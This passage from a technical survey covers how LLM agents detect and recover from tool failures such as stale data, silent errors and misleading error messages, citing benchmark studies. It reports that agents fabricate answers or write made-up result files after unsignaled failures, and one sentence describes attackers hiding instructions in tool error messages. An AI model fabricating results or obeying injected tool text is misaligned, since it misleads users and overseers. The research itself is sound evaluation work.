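That is only partly true. A client that receives an Age of 95 and a permitted maximum of 60 can calculate that the response expired 35 seconds ago, but not that the cache tried to reach the original server and failed. The change also makes more work for the recipient, because a program that could once look for one code now has to find two numbers and compare them. Losing the old warning made little practical difference, since hardly anyone sent it, but developers of agent tools can't rely on an ordinary web cache to label an old answer as old.

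The server that owns the data can still forbid caches from serving expired answers. If it marks a response "must-revalidate", a cache that can't check the expired copy has to return an error. The IETF reserves this for cases where an unchecked copy could cause incorrect operation, such as a financial transaction that silently fails to happen. A client can also ask for a recent response, for instance one no more than five seconds old, but the 2022 standard lets caches ignore such requests.

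### Stale data in AgentCheck

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tests how agents handle stale data and other faults. The software runs an agent once with working tools and records every tool response. It then runs the agent again with the same responses, but alters one of them. There are 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. Four types concern tool execution (such as timeouts), four concern data quality (such as stale or off-topic answers) and four concern security. An agent passes a stale-data scenario if it tells the user that the value may be out of date, and a timeout scenario if it acknowledges the problem and doesn't invent a result.

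Mazumder and Lia tested five agent configurations. Two used the same Gemini model, one with plain tool calling and the other with ReAct, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions.

| Agent | Stale data (of 10) | Timeouts (of 10) | All scenarios (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain | 5 | 10 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReAct | 6 | 10 | 96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 10 | 105 |
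| Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | 3 | 77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5 | 10 | 89 |

Four of the five agents handled every timeout but only about half of the stale answers. Most of these models were small or already old in 2026, so a stronger model might do better. But although DeepSeek had the highest total by a wide margin, it did no better than the others on stale data.

In one scenario, the user asks for the current population of India and wants the most recent figure. The tool would normally return about 1.43 billion, from 2024. AgentCheck replaces this with the 2011 census count of about 1.21 billion, and the only sign of the change is the year in the response. Both Gemini agents and Llama presented the 2011 count as current, though Llama mentioned the census year in the same sentence. DeepSeek pointed out that the count was old and added the 2024 estimate, and GPT-4.1 mini answered with the 2024 figure.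 That figure was about two years old when the paper appeared, so the scenario counts 1.43 billion as close enough to the present population, but not 1.21 billion.

Mazumder and Lia then tried several remedies on Llama, the weakest agent. A wrapper that repeated failed calls raised Llama's timeout score from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10. Its stale-data score was 4 without any remedy, and 3 or 4 with each remedy and with all of them combined. The drop from 4 to 3 means little, because Llama's scores without a remedy also varied between experiments. On off-topic answers, for example, it passed 1 of 10 scenarios in one experiment and 3 of 10 in another.

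Retries don't fix stale answers because the wrapper repeats a call only when it detects a timeout or an error message, and a stale answer contains neither. Repeating the call anyway might not help outside the experiment, since a cache would probably return the same old value. Mazumder and Lia suggest checking timestamps or setting rules for how recent a source must be. Retries scored perfectly on timeouts partly because AgentCheck makes a single call time out, so the repeated call gets the real response. If the server were down, the repeated call would time out too.

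Mazumder and Lia adapted many of the timeout scenarios from an existing benchmark but wrote the stale-data scenarios themselves, and they advise reading the findings as a hypothesis. An agent has a fair chance of recognizing stale data if the response includes a year, but it may have none if the value is undated. For this reason, *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) leaves stale values out of its benchmark of unannounced tool errors. Because Mazumder and Lia chose the clues in their scenarios, AgentCheck's scores measure how well agents use those clues, not how often real tools provide any.

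## Signaled and unsignaled failures

The detectability axis separates failures that a tool's response signals from those it doesn't. When a tool returns a stale price without a date, nothing in the response shows the agent that the service has failed. If the response had included a warning that the price feed was down, the price would be just as wrong, but the agent could have looked elsewhere.

Avižienis and colleagues trace the difference to a mechanism inside the service that checks whether the delivered service is correct. If the mechanism detects a loss and sends the user a warning, the failure is signaled. Any other failure is unsignaled. Papers on agents often call the two kinds explicit and implicit, or loud and quiet, and their usual name for an unsignaled content failure is a silent error. (Silence is something else, because in a silence nothing arrives.)

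The checking mechanism can itself fail, either by missing a failure or by raising a false alarm, which is a warning about correct service. For example, a weather tool that treats every temperature above 45°C as a sensor fault will raise a false alarm in Death Valley in July, and it will miss a broken sensor that reads 20°C when the actual temperature is 35°C. An error message that correctly rejects a mistaken request is not a false alarm.

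A service that has lost only part of its function can signal a degraded mode, ranging from a minor reduction to emergency service or a safe shutdown. For example, a price-comparison tool does this when it reports that it reached only 140 of 200 shops. If it returns the same offer without the number of shops, the caller gets the reduced service without the signal.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose 5% of a tool's calls fail, the tool signals 80% of these failures, and it raises a false alarm on 1% of correct calls. Out of 10,000 calls, one would expect:

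| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Correct | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
| Total | 495 | 9,505 | 10,000 |

A result without a warning is wrong in 100 of 9,505 cases, or about 1.05% of the time. A warning indicates a real failure in 400 of 495 cases, or about 81%. If f is the share of calls that fail, s the share of failures with a signal and a the share of correct calls with a false alarm, the two probabilities are

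P(failed | no warning) = f(1 − s) / [f(1 − s) + (1 − f)(1 − a)]

P(failed | warning) = fs / [fs + (1 − f)a].

Even a 1% error rate matters when an agent makes many calls. If 1.05% of the results without warnings are wrong and errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 such results is wrong is 1 − (1 − 0.0105)⁵⁰, or about 41%. If the tool signals only 20% of its failures, 4.1% of the results without warnings are wrong, and the chance rises to about 88%.

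Real failures are often not independent. If a frozen price feed makes either all 50 results wrong or none of them, the chance of at least one wrong value is only 1.05%, but when that happens, all 50 are wrong. The expected number of wrong values is about 0.5 whether or not the failures are independent. Comparing the results with one another may expose a single bad value, but it won't help if the same fault has affected them all.

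The value of a warning depends on how often the tool fails. If only 0.5% of calls fail and the check works as before, 10,000 calls produce 40 signaled failures and about 100 false alarms, so only 29% of warnings are real. False alarms on a weather lookup lead to a few repeated calls, but a false alarm on a payment may lead the agent to pay twice.

### Signaled, detectable and detected

If a shop's tool returns −$40 as the price of a kettle with no warning, the failure is unsignaled but detectable, because anyone who knows that prices can't be negative can tell the price is wrong. Bondavalli and Simoncini's *Failure Classification with Respect to Detection* (1990) classifies failures by this kind of detectability. An agent may still miss the error and copy −$40 into a spreadsheet with 200 other prices.

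Whether the service sent a warning can be determined from the tool's response alone, but whether a failure is detectable also depends on what the agent using the tool knows. A price of $19 for a kettle that costs $91 looks normal to an agent with no other information, but not to one that has just seen the kettle's price at three other shops.

Timeouts are easy to misclassify because the model might receive the same error message whether the failure is signaled or unsignaled. If a tool never responds, the failure is unsignaled because the tool sent no warning, but an agent with a deadline can detect it. The agent's own software then typically writes a timeout error message for the model. If the tool itself stops waiting for a slow data provider and returns an error message, the failure is signaled.

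Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, measured how often agents notice a detectable failure. They sent requests to commercial APIs, including these four to a service that searches for people by seniority and company size:

| Seniority | Employees | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | (omitted) | 160,884 |

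All four responses had a success status code. The service recognizes "vp" but not "vice_president", and it requires a comma in the range where the third request has a hyphen. It discarded the hyphenated range, which is why the third count equals the fourth. Although the caller arguably made the mistake, the published schema accepted any text in these fields, and zero is a false count of vice presidents. A caller can detect both failures by repeating the request without the suspect filter. A careful caller might do this after a count of zero, but has little reason to after a plausible count of 160,884 people.

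Twelve language models then ran ordinary search tasks for which the schema didn't list the accepted terms. In 94 runs, the agent ended up with zero rows. It tried a different value in 11 of these runs (12%) and never recovered a result. Agents looking for information security staff tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the accepted term was "it". One agent dropped the filter and received 42,619,384 rows, a strong hint that the filter was at fault, but then went back to guessing terms.

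In 41% of the runs, the agent told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. Li and colleagues count only a retry as detection. Most answers included some hedging, so more agents may have suspected a problem than the number of retries suggests.

Some failures are even harder to notice. A car-search API describes its condition field as "used or new", although it also accepts "cpo" for certified pre-owned cars. In all 23 attempts to search for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent "used" and got plausible listings of the wrong kind. The response matches the request the model sent, so only someone who knows what the user wanted could detect the failure.

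### Why some bad requests get an error message

In the same study, Li and colleagues also examined when services signal a problem. They sent 219 altered requests to endpoints from 27 vendors and sorted the parameters by how the documentation states their limits. When the schema stated the limit in machine-readable form, such as a list of allowed values, all 111 bad requests produced an error message. When only the prose description stated the limit, 44 of 61 bad requests failed without a signal.

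The vendors' software produced only one of the 111 error messages. The other 110 came from Monid, a service that gives access to many vendors' APIs and checks each request against the schema before passing it on. Monid's validator is a checking mechanism in the sense of the 2004 taxonomy, and it can check only what the schema contains. The perfect score therefore mostly reflects what any validator does. The 44 of 61 is more informative, because those requests reached the vendors. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid, and they tested only endpoints available through it.

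Adding the accepted values to one parameter's schema reduced unsignaled failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. Most of the reduction came from the models reading the list and choosing a valid value before any checking took place.

### How a signal gets lost or invented on the way

A warning passes through several layers of software before a model reads it. Suppose a tool searches an index of medical papers, and the index is down.

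At the first layer, HTTP, every response starts with a status code. A code of 200 means success, codes in the 400s indicate a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s indicate a problem at the server. Some APIs return 200 even after a failure and put the error in the body of the response, so a program that checks only the status code would record a success. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation describes this behavior for failed searches, such as those that exceed a rate limit. Anthropic's API documentation also warns that an error can occur after a 200 in a streamed response, because the server has to send the code first.

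The status code can also be misleading about the cause of a failure. One vendor in Li and colleagues' study returned a bare 400 (bad request) instead of the standard 429 when callers sent requests too fast. An agent that trusts the 400 will rewrite a valid request. To avoid mistaking rate limiting for invalid requests in their own data, the researchers slowed down and repeated every rejected request, since an invalid request fails every time.

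The wrapper, the code that turns the API's response into a tool result, can then remove the index's failure signal. A developer who doesn't want the tool to crash may have written the wrapper to return an empty list whenever the index doesn't respond. The agent receives what looks like a successful search with no hits and may report that nobody has studied the question. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) lists success responses after an underlying tool failure as one of its fault categories.

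A failure can also go unsignaled because the developer forgot to flag it. The *CallToolResult* page for the official Model Context Protocol (MCP) PHP library shows that the isError field is false by default, so a result counts as a success unless the developer's code marks it as a failure.

A wrapper can also report an error when the tool call succeeded. Suppose it sets isError whenever the output contains the word "error". If the tool searches server logs, correct results will often contain that word, and the agent will be told that those calls failed.

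The third layer is the Model Context Protocol (MCP) result. The current MCP specification, from July 2026, gives failed and successful results the same resultType, "complete", so a program has to check isError to distinguish them. This field can only be true or false, so a developer who wants to signal a degraded mode has to describe it in the content. The specification also requires structured results to match the tool's output schema and recommends that clients check this, but an empty list of papers would normally pass this check.

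In Mehan's audit of failed calls, the fields that a program can read without interpreting text never gave the specific cause of a failure. Error code −32602, for instance, covered both nonexistent tools and invalid arguments. Someone who also read the text could identify the cause in 19 of the 21 cases. None of the results indicated whether the call was safe to repeat. The sample contains no timeouts or half-finished actions, for which that information would matter most.

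Finally, the client decides what to pass to the model. An MCP result can contain both text and structured data. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey of clients, found that ten forward only the text, four drop the text if structured data is present, and four forward both. If a tool puts a warning in only one of these, the warning will not reach some models. The failure still counts as signaled, because the warning crossed the tool-call boundary before the client dropped it.

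The person using the agent may be shown less about a failed call than the model receives. Zapier, which connects agents to other companies' apps, warns customers that some clients don't display the error details, even though Zapier's server has recorded them.

Even a warning that reaches the model may not help it much. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) examined 3,001 error messages, labeled by AI agents, from the 150 most-starred MCP servers on GitHub. Half of the next steps the messages recommend are right only under conditions the server can't observe, such as which tools the caller has. Of 67 recommended steps for login problems, 62 require a configuration change, a web page or a terminal command, so a developer can follow them but an agent with only MCP tools can't.

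### The ToolUniverse audit

In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for unsignaled failures in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. They count an interaction as a silent failure if the call appears to succeed, the returned information is insufficient for the task, and neither the agent nor the user learns of the limitation.

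The researchers sampled 63 databases and other resources. A language model compared each one's documentation, website, API and wrapper, and listed places where information might get lost. An agent then ran test queries for each suspected failure, repeating them with different inputs where possible, and a language model judged the outcomes. Two of the researchers checked 198 test cases from 15 of the resources by hand and confirmed 91 failures.

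Of these, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper, both on the tool's side of the tool-call boundary. Missing data or fields were the most common problem in this audit, with 38 occurrences, followed by problems with searching, filtering or ranking, with 20. Only four involved poor error handling or a false report of success.

EMDB, a database of molecular structures, has more than 61,000 entries, but a search through its wrapper returns at most 1,000 rows. An agent that doesn't know about the limit may present those rows as complete. The ClinicalTrials.gov website shows "No Results Posted" for a trial that hasn't reported results, but the wrapper returns a success status and an empty field, so the agent can't tell whether the trial has no results or the tool failed to fetch them.

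The researchers confirmed failures in 91 of the 198 tests (46%), but they tested only places where they already suspected a failure. The audit therefore shows where such failures arise, but not how often an ordinary query encounters one. The researchers also describe the 15 resources as randomly selected in one passage and as selected because they had documented candidate failures in another.

The researchers' definition is also broader than the detectability axis. It includes functions that a website offers but its API lacks. If a function was never part of the API's specification, its absence is a limitation of the specification, not a failure. The definition also includes misreadings by the agent. For instance, the ChIP-Atlas database scores its findings as −10 log₁₀(q), where q is a measure of statistical significance, so a score of 500 means that q is 10⁻⁵⁰. The agent mistook the 500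 for a raw count, which was the agent's failure because the tool had returned the correct value.

Singh and colleagues noticed that their agent usually reported explicit errors to the user but often did not mention possible truncation. Other experiments have measured this difference directly.

### The same error message in a different place

An agent can respond badly even to a signaled failure. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested whether a model's next action depends on where in the conversation an error message appears. The study used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and three kinds of error. The model should repeat the call after a temporary failure, correct the arguments after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after an unrecoverable one.

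The first study used 60 invented scenarios with read-only tools. When the error message stayed in the tool result, where agents normally receive it, five of the first six models retried the call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers instead removed the failed call from the conversation and described it in a note attached to the user's message, the same five models almost always responded correctly to temporary and fixable errors. Adding a sentence of advice, for example that a retry should succeed, also helped most models.

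The note had a serious side effect on the sixth model, Llama 3.1 8B, which kept calling tools after unrecoverable errors. The model stopped in 0 of 60 cases when the researchers added the instruction "Do not call any tool again", but in 59 of 60 when they instead put a new user message after the failed call.

The second study therefore compared two ways of delivering the same note and advice. One removed the failed call, as before, and the other kept it and added the note in a new user turn. Llama 3.3 70B stopped after unrecoverable errors in 95% of cases with no intervention, 2% with the failed call removed, and 100% with the call kept and a new turn added. On average, the new turn was better by 3.9 percentage points among the smaller models and 5.3 among the larger ones, but the difference disappears without the two Llama models. Because both methods included advice on what to do, the scores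 measure whether a model follows advice, not whether it can diagnose a failure.

In the third study, Woo and colleagues built the new-turn method into an inference engine, the software that runs a model. The engine has to detect failures from error flags and typical wording because it has no access to what happened inside the tool. On ToolMaze, a benchmark that injects tool faults, the method raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on the Loud/Quiet benchmark.

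The engine's main weakness was in recognizing faults. On ToolMaze it gave the right advice for 29.8% of explicit errors, the wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest. A client that knew the kind of every injected fault outperformed the engine by another 16.8 points with the smaller models and 18.5 with the larger ones, even though it left its advice in the tool result, which had been the less effective position. This suggests that accurate information about a fault matters more than where the advice appears, and a tool's developer can supply that information more reliably than software that has to guess from the wording.

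Woo and colleagues also ran a coding agent with each of two Qwen models on six tasks in which a data service refused access. With the engine's notes, the agent reported the refusal in all 12 runs. Without them, the agent using the smaller model reported it in 67% of runs and wrote a file of made-up results in 33%, while with the larger model it did each in 50%. The samples are small, and none of the 13 models is close to the strongest of 2026, which may be less affected by where a message appears.

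The method also creates a security risk because it copies text from a tool into a user turn, and models generally give user turns more authority than tool outputs. An attacker who controls a tool could therefore hide instructions in an error message.

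## Experiments on how agents handle failures with and without an error message

Researchers usually study how agents respond to tool failures by causing the failures themselves. They put software between the agent and a working tool to replace some of the correct results with error messages or wrong values, as Mazumder and Lia did with stale data. Because the researchers know which results they altered, they can compare how an agent behaves after failures with an error message and after failures without one.

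### A broken calculator

In an early experiment of this kind, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024, *Tools Fail*) gave five language models 300 simple arithmetic equations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with a calculator's output for each. They had made each output wrong by changing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign. The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy was up to 47% lower than without a calculator.

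When the models wrote out their reasoning, adding a short disclaimer that the tool can be wrong, with a request to verify its output, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, already at 86% and 93%, gained only two or three points.

The researchers then mixed in 300 correct outputs and asked the models only to accept or reject each one. Without a disclaimer, GPT-4 judged 92% correctly and GPT-3.5 79%. Warnings made the smaller models reject many correct outputs too, so part of their apparent success at catching errors came from rejecting outputs indiscriminately. Rejections also depended more on how many characters had changed than on the size of the numerical error. For example, −123 differs from 123 by one character and 119 differs by two, although 119 is numerically much closer.

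Vision-language models did less well at judging the object detector and action planner of a simulated household robot. Their best F1 scores, which account for both misses and false alarms, were between 60 and 69 out of 100.

In all of these tests, the model saw a single output and had little else to do. An agent in the middle of a task must follow a plan and read many results, and usually nobody asks it whether a particular result is right.

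### Noticing a fault during a task

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how agents handle failures with and without an error message. Its 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated systems, such as a file system, a car or a trading account, over several turns of conversation. The 1,920 trials used six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families.

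In most trials, Kraishan injected one fault. A timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter each produced an error message. In a fourth condition, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. Another language model, which wasn't told whether there had been a fault, read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgment matched Kraishan's in 86% of the 92 trials that both coded.

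| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The agents detected 91.3% of the faults that came with an error message. They recognized the three kinds almost equally often, although each requires a different next step. They did not mention wrong values in 41% of trials.

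The 26.8% in the first row is a baseline for false alarms. The simulated systems produce some error messages of their own, such as for a login problem or an insufficient balance, and agents acknowledged 90% of these. Kraishan excluded these errors from the baseline, so it covers only calls that succeeded. Some of the remarks counted in the baseline may concern a real difficulty elsewhere in the task, and the judge will have misread others.

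Without the baseline, one might conclude that agents detect 58.8% of wrong values. But an agent that remarks on problems in a quarter of normal trials will sometimes do so by coincidence when a value happens to be wrong. If these unrelated remarks are equally common in both conditions, the wrong value itself prompted a remark in only

1 − (1 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.268) ≈ 44%

of trials. The baseline also limits the use of an agent's remarks as an alarm. Suppose 5% of a tool's results are wrong without a signal. By the formula for the value of a warning, only about 10% of the agent's remarks would then concern a wrong result, and 2.9% of the results that it accepted without comment would still be wrong.

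The recovery rates in the last column of the table are less reassuring than they look. Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if the simulated system ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. Because the models' outputs vary from run to run, two fault-free runs ended in the same state in only 63.3% of cases, so the 60.4% rate for wrong values is within normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate.

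Wrong values had little effect on end states, partly because the measure doesn't cover what the agent tells its user. If an agent reads a wrong fuel level and reports it to the driver, the simulated car still ends in the correct state. The fault also occurred only once, so any later call returned correct data.

For the same reasons, the study can't show whether noticing a fault helps agents recover. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed a fault and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. When Kraishan compared trials with the same kind of fault, agents that noticed it recovered more often, but this association was weaker and no longer statistically significant when the compared trials also used the same model.

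### From noticing to a correct answer

RITE, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, measures whether the agent's final answer is right. Each of its 167 cases starts from a recorded run of one of nine e-commerce workflows. The agent receives the record up to a certain value and must then finish the task in at most 25 steps. Each case has three versions, in which that value is correct, replaced by a visible failure (such as an error message or an empty field) or replaced by a plausible wrong value. The versions are otherwise identical, so a difference in success can be attributed to that value.

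| Version | Success, range over ten models | Noticed, range over ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 71.6–82.7% | – |
| Visible failure | 50.7–56.4% | 46.8–59.4% |
| Silent error | 27.7–40.3% | 20.8–33.6% |

Every model did worse with a silent error than with a visible failure. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate with silent errors, about half its rate with correct values.

In one case, the recorded category of an article a user had read was changed from "Finance, Stocks" to "Pet, Cat". The agent, running on GLM-5.2, had to decide whether to recommend finance or pet content. The request mentioned the user's interest in news about CATL, a battery manufacturer. The agent looked up summaries of videos the user had watched, which were about comedy, daily life and public speaking. It took the absence of finance videos as support for the pet category and recommended cat litter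 and canned cat food.

An agent can recover from such an error by repeating the call that produced the value. RITE replays recorded responses, so the repeated call returns the correct value. Agents repeated the call in only 147 of about 1,575 runs with a silent error, or 9%. Among the runs in which the agent noticed the error, the success rate was 65.5% if it repeated the call and 38.7% if it didn't. The difference may overstate the benefit, since agents may be more likely to repeat a call in easy cases.

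Of the 147 repeated calls, 87 returned the correct value and 60 returned something that matched neither the correct value nor the wrong one. The agent may have changed the arguments in those 60 calls, which could explain the different output because calls without a matching record can go to a live version of the tool.

Some agents failed even after they obtained good data. In a task about a live stream, one agent inherited a time interval shifted by 140 seconds. It repeated the call, got the correct interval and used it to fetch the viewers' comments. When another tool returned no information about the stages of the stream, the agent assumed the opening stage had lasted ten minutes and picked the wrong comment as the last one. Other agents merged two topics when they should have chosen one, or added claims that the corrected data didn't support.

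Agents kept only 18% of their usual success when the wrong value was a category that was too broad or too narrow, compared with 61% when it was a similar but different product or person. They noticed wrong numbers most often (34% of runs) but still kept only 30% of their usual success. They noticed errors early in a workflow more often than late ones (26% against 12%), but the early errors did more harm, probably because more of the later steps depended on them.

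The absolute success rates may be too low. A language model graded the answers and accepted only 69 of 100 runs that human annotators also checked, while the annotators judged by majority vote that 89 had solved the task. This affects the comparison between the three versions less, because the same model graded all of them. The labels for whether the agent noticed the failure agreed with the human majority in 87 of 100 runs.

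### Partial data and made-up answers

An agent that can't get the data it needs may say so, or it may confidently give a wrong answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measured how often each happens. Its testbed, RetryRealistic, has 30 tasks in which agents work with real files, databases and a local web server. The researchers injected nine types of fault and always left another route to the answer. Four models completed 2,100 runs with an assigned fault, although in 118 of them the agent never made the call that would have triggered it.

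Overall, 45.6% of runs ended in a correct answer, 37.1% in an honest failure and 17.3% in what Kaynar and colleagues call a fabrication. Honest failures include both reports that the data is unavailable and runs that give no answer. A fabrication is any answer that asserts a wrong or unsupported value, even if the agent didn't invent it. For example, one agent correctly read and added up the rows it had received, but these were only half of the rows in the file, so it reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

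Truncated results of this kind led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the operating system denied access to a file. Because different faults may also affect different tasks and tools, the researchers ran another experiment in which they varied only the payload, the content returned by the failed call. They kept the tool, the point of the fault and its persistence the same.

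| Payload | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Each payload had 324 runs (27 tasks, four models and three repetitions). At that sample size, the difference between an empty result and a denial could easily be chance, but the gap between partial data and the other two is too large to be explained by chance.

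Empty results led to fewer fabrications than partial data, although in both cases the data exists and the response doesn't indicate that any is missing. This suggests that the lack of a signal isn't enough to cause fabrication, and that an agent is most likely to give a wrong answer when it has plausible material to build one from. Honest failures were about equally common with all three payloads, so the extra fabrications with partial data replaced correct answers. After a denial, agents more often found the other route.

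The effect varied between models. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial, while the figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 37% and 33%.

Kaynar and colleagues describe the mechanism as "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts faulty data on first contact and builds on it. The data don't support the alternative explanation that agents make things up after many failed attempts. Agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times made things up in 7% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried once or not at all. When the data was partial or malformed, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) contains similar evidence from longer tasks. After an unsignaled failure, agents passed the bad value on to another tool in 42.2% of cases, but they never passed on an error message as if it were a value.

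### Why the rates differ between studies

Agents noticed 58.8% of wrong values in Kraishan's trials but only 21% to 34% in RITE. Zhang and colleagues count an error as noticed only if the agent also acts on it, such as by calling the tool again, whereas Kraishan's judge only checked whether the agent remarked on it. This would also explain why agents noticed only about 50% of even the visible failures in RITE. Kraishan's wrong values also sometimes contradicted what the agent already knew, as when a car had more fuel than its tank could hold. Zhang and colleagues chose wrong values that looked reasonable in context, and their agents continued from a record of steps they hadn't taken themselves.

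The measures of success also differ. Suppose an agent reads a wrong price and passes it on to the user. Kaynar and colleagues would count this as a fabrication and Zhang and colleagues as an unsolved task, but Kraishan's measure of recovery would not register it, because nothing in the simulated system has changed. The finding that corruption barely affects end states is therefore compatible with the large losses in RITE.

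Despite these differences, agents handled failures worse in every study when there was no clear error message. Agents noticed wrong values less often than error messages in Kraishan's trials, all ten models in RITE solved fewer tasks after silent errors than after visible failures, and all four models in RetryRealistic fabricated more with partial data than with a denial. The size of the gap depends on how plausible the wrong values are and whether the agent has anything to compare them with. Researchers chose both, so the percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents are misled.

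### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning had mixed effects in two studies. Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which reason at length before answering, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models detected faults less often, by 9.3 percentage points, but were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action. Their recovery rate was about the same. Kaynar and colleagues removed chain-of-thought, the reasoning that an agent writes out before each action. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% on partial data, while the share of correct answers stayed the same.

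Kraishan's trials compared some reasoning with more of it, since the ordinary models could still write out their thoughts between tool calls, whereas Kaynar and colleagues compared some reasoning with none. A little reasoning may well give an agent the chance to remark that a result looks incomplete, while longer reasoning may go mostly into planning the next step.

The outcomes differ too. Kraishan measured what agents wrote about a result, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as having missed it. Reasoning models might leave faults unmentioned more often if they work through a problem privately and then act. That would fit with their being more ready to change course, although Kraishan reads this readiness as a sign that deliberation helps more with finding alternatives than with checking values.

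Kraishan's result also comes from only three pairs of models. The difference in noticing was largest for Qwen (16.6 points), for Claude it depended on which statistical model was used, and for DeepSeek it was not significant. DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they were not executed. The effect of removing chain-of-thought is better supported because each model was compared with itself and the effect appeared in all four models.

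Sun and colleagues had already found that reasoning can help or hurt depending on the task. It made models better at answering the equations despite a broken calculator, but it lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy at accepting or rejecting outputs from 79% to 70%. In most of the errors with reasoning, the model rejected a correct output after miscopying the equation in its working.

### Telling agents to check

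The cheapest remedy is a sentence in the prompt. All four groups of researchers tried one or something close to it, with different results.

| Researchers | Instruction | Effect on unsignaled failures |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The tool can be wrong, so verify its output | Accuracy rose by 2 to 35 points |
| Kraishan | After each call, check whether the result is what you expected | Noticing went from 60.6% to 59.6% |
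| Zhang and colleagues | Treat each result as potentially unreliable and reflect before using it | More noticing and repeated calls, modest gains in success |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Report unavailable data and never make up a value | Fabrication on partial data went from 38% to 40% |

The disclaimer worked in the calculator experiment because the models had only one output to check and could often do the arithmetic themselves. Kraishan's agents had to keep checking throughout a longer task, and they often had no way to work out the right value. Kraishan tested the instruction on only one pair of Claude models, so it may work better on others.

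The honesty prompt in RetryRealistic lowered overall fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%, but the gain came mostly from failures with an error message. After a denied file access, for example, fabrication fell from 15% to 6%. An agent can follow an instruction to report missing data only if it knows that data is missing.

Zhang and colleagues tested their State Checker, which makes the agent reflect before it uses a result, with three models on 81 of their cases. With the checker, GLM-5.2 repeated the call that had produced the wrong value more than three times as often, and all three models noticed more errors. Task success rose less than repeated calls or noticed errors, and Claude Opus 4.8 noticed more errors without solving any more tasks. This fits the finding that agents sometimes lose a corrected value before they give their answer.

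A more detailed prompt did better in ToolMaze, the benchmark that Woo and colleagues also used. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) told agents to check that the expected fields were present and that values and types made sense, and to stop and report any step they couldn't complete. All nine models improved their overall scores, by 1.5 to 20.8 points. With silent errors that occurred only once, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 6.75% to 43.25%.

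ToolMaze's errors suit a skeptical prompt because many are violations of physics, missing fields or internal contradictions that an agent can recognize from the result alone. Permission to stop may also have raised the scores, since stopping counts as success when a task has no way around a permanent fault. Skepticism seems to help less when errors are harder to see. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), a skeptical prompt improved answers based on unreliable search results by only 1.4 to 5.7 F1 points.

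Whether the agent can skip the check may also matter. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave two Claude models 31 mathematics problems and corrupted at most one tool result in each. Without a check, Haiku 4.5 solved 72.4% of the problems that had a corrupted result, and Sonnet 5 solved 81.5%. When the software sent every answer back once for reconsideration, both solved all of them. An optional reviewer hardly helped, because the agents called it in only 7 of 54 trials.

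The perfect scores partly reflect easy conditions. The models could solve most of the problems without a tool, and in 11 of the 55 trials that required them to reconsider, they repeated the call and got the correct result because the corruption had occurred only once. The samples are also small, and the improvement for Sonnet 5 falls just short of significance (p = 0.0625).

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) separated the effect of telling an agent to verify its answer from the effect of giving it a second attempt. Their agents answered questions about small data tables while a program corrupted the first relevant tool result but left the tables intact. On 118 tasks, an agent with a single attempt was right 89% of the time, and one that simply started again and gave its second answer was right 100% of the time. An agent that was given its first answer and told to verify it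 was right 90% of the time, or 97% if it also had a checklist. Automatic scoring may have understated the verifying agent's accuracy, since human graders raised its score from 80% to 100% on a subset of 20 tasks. Either way, the instruction showed no advantage over a plain second attempt.

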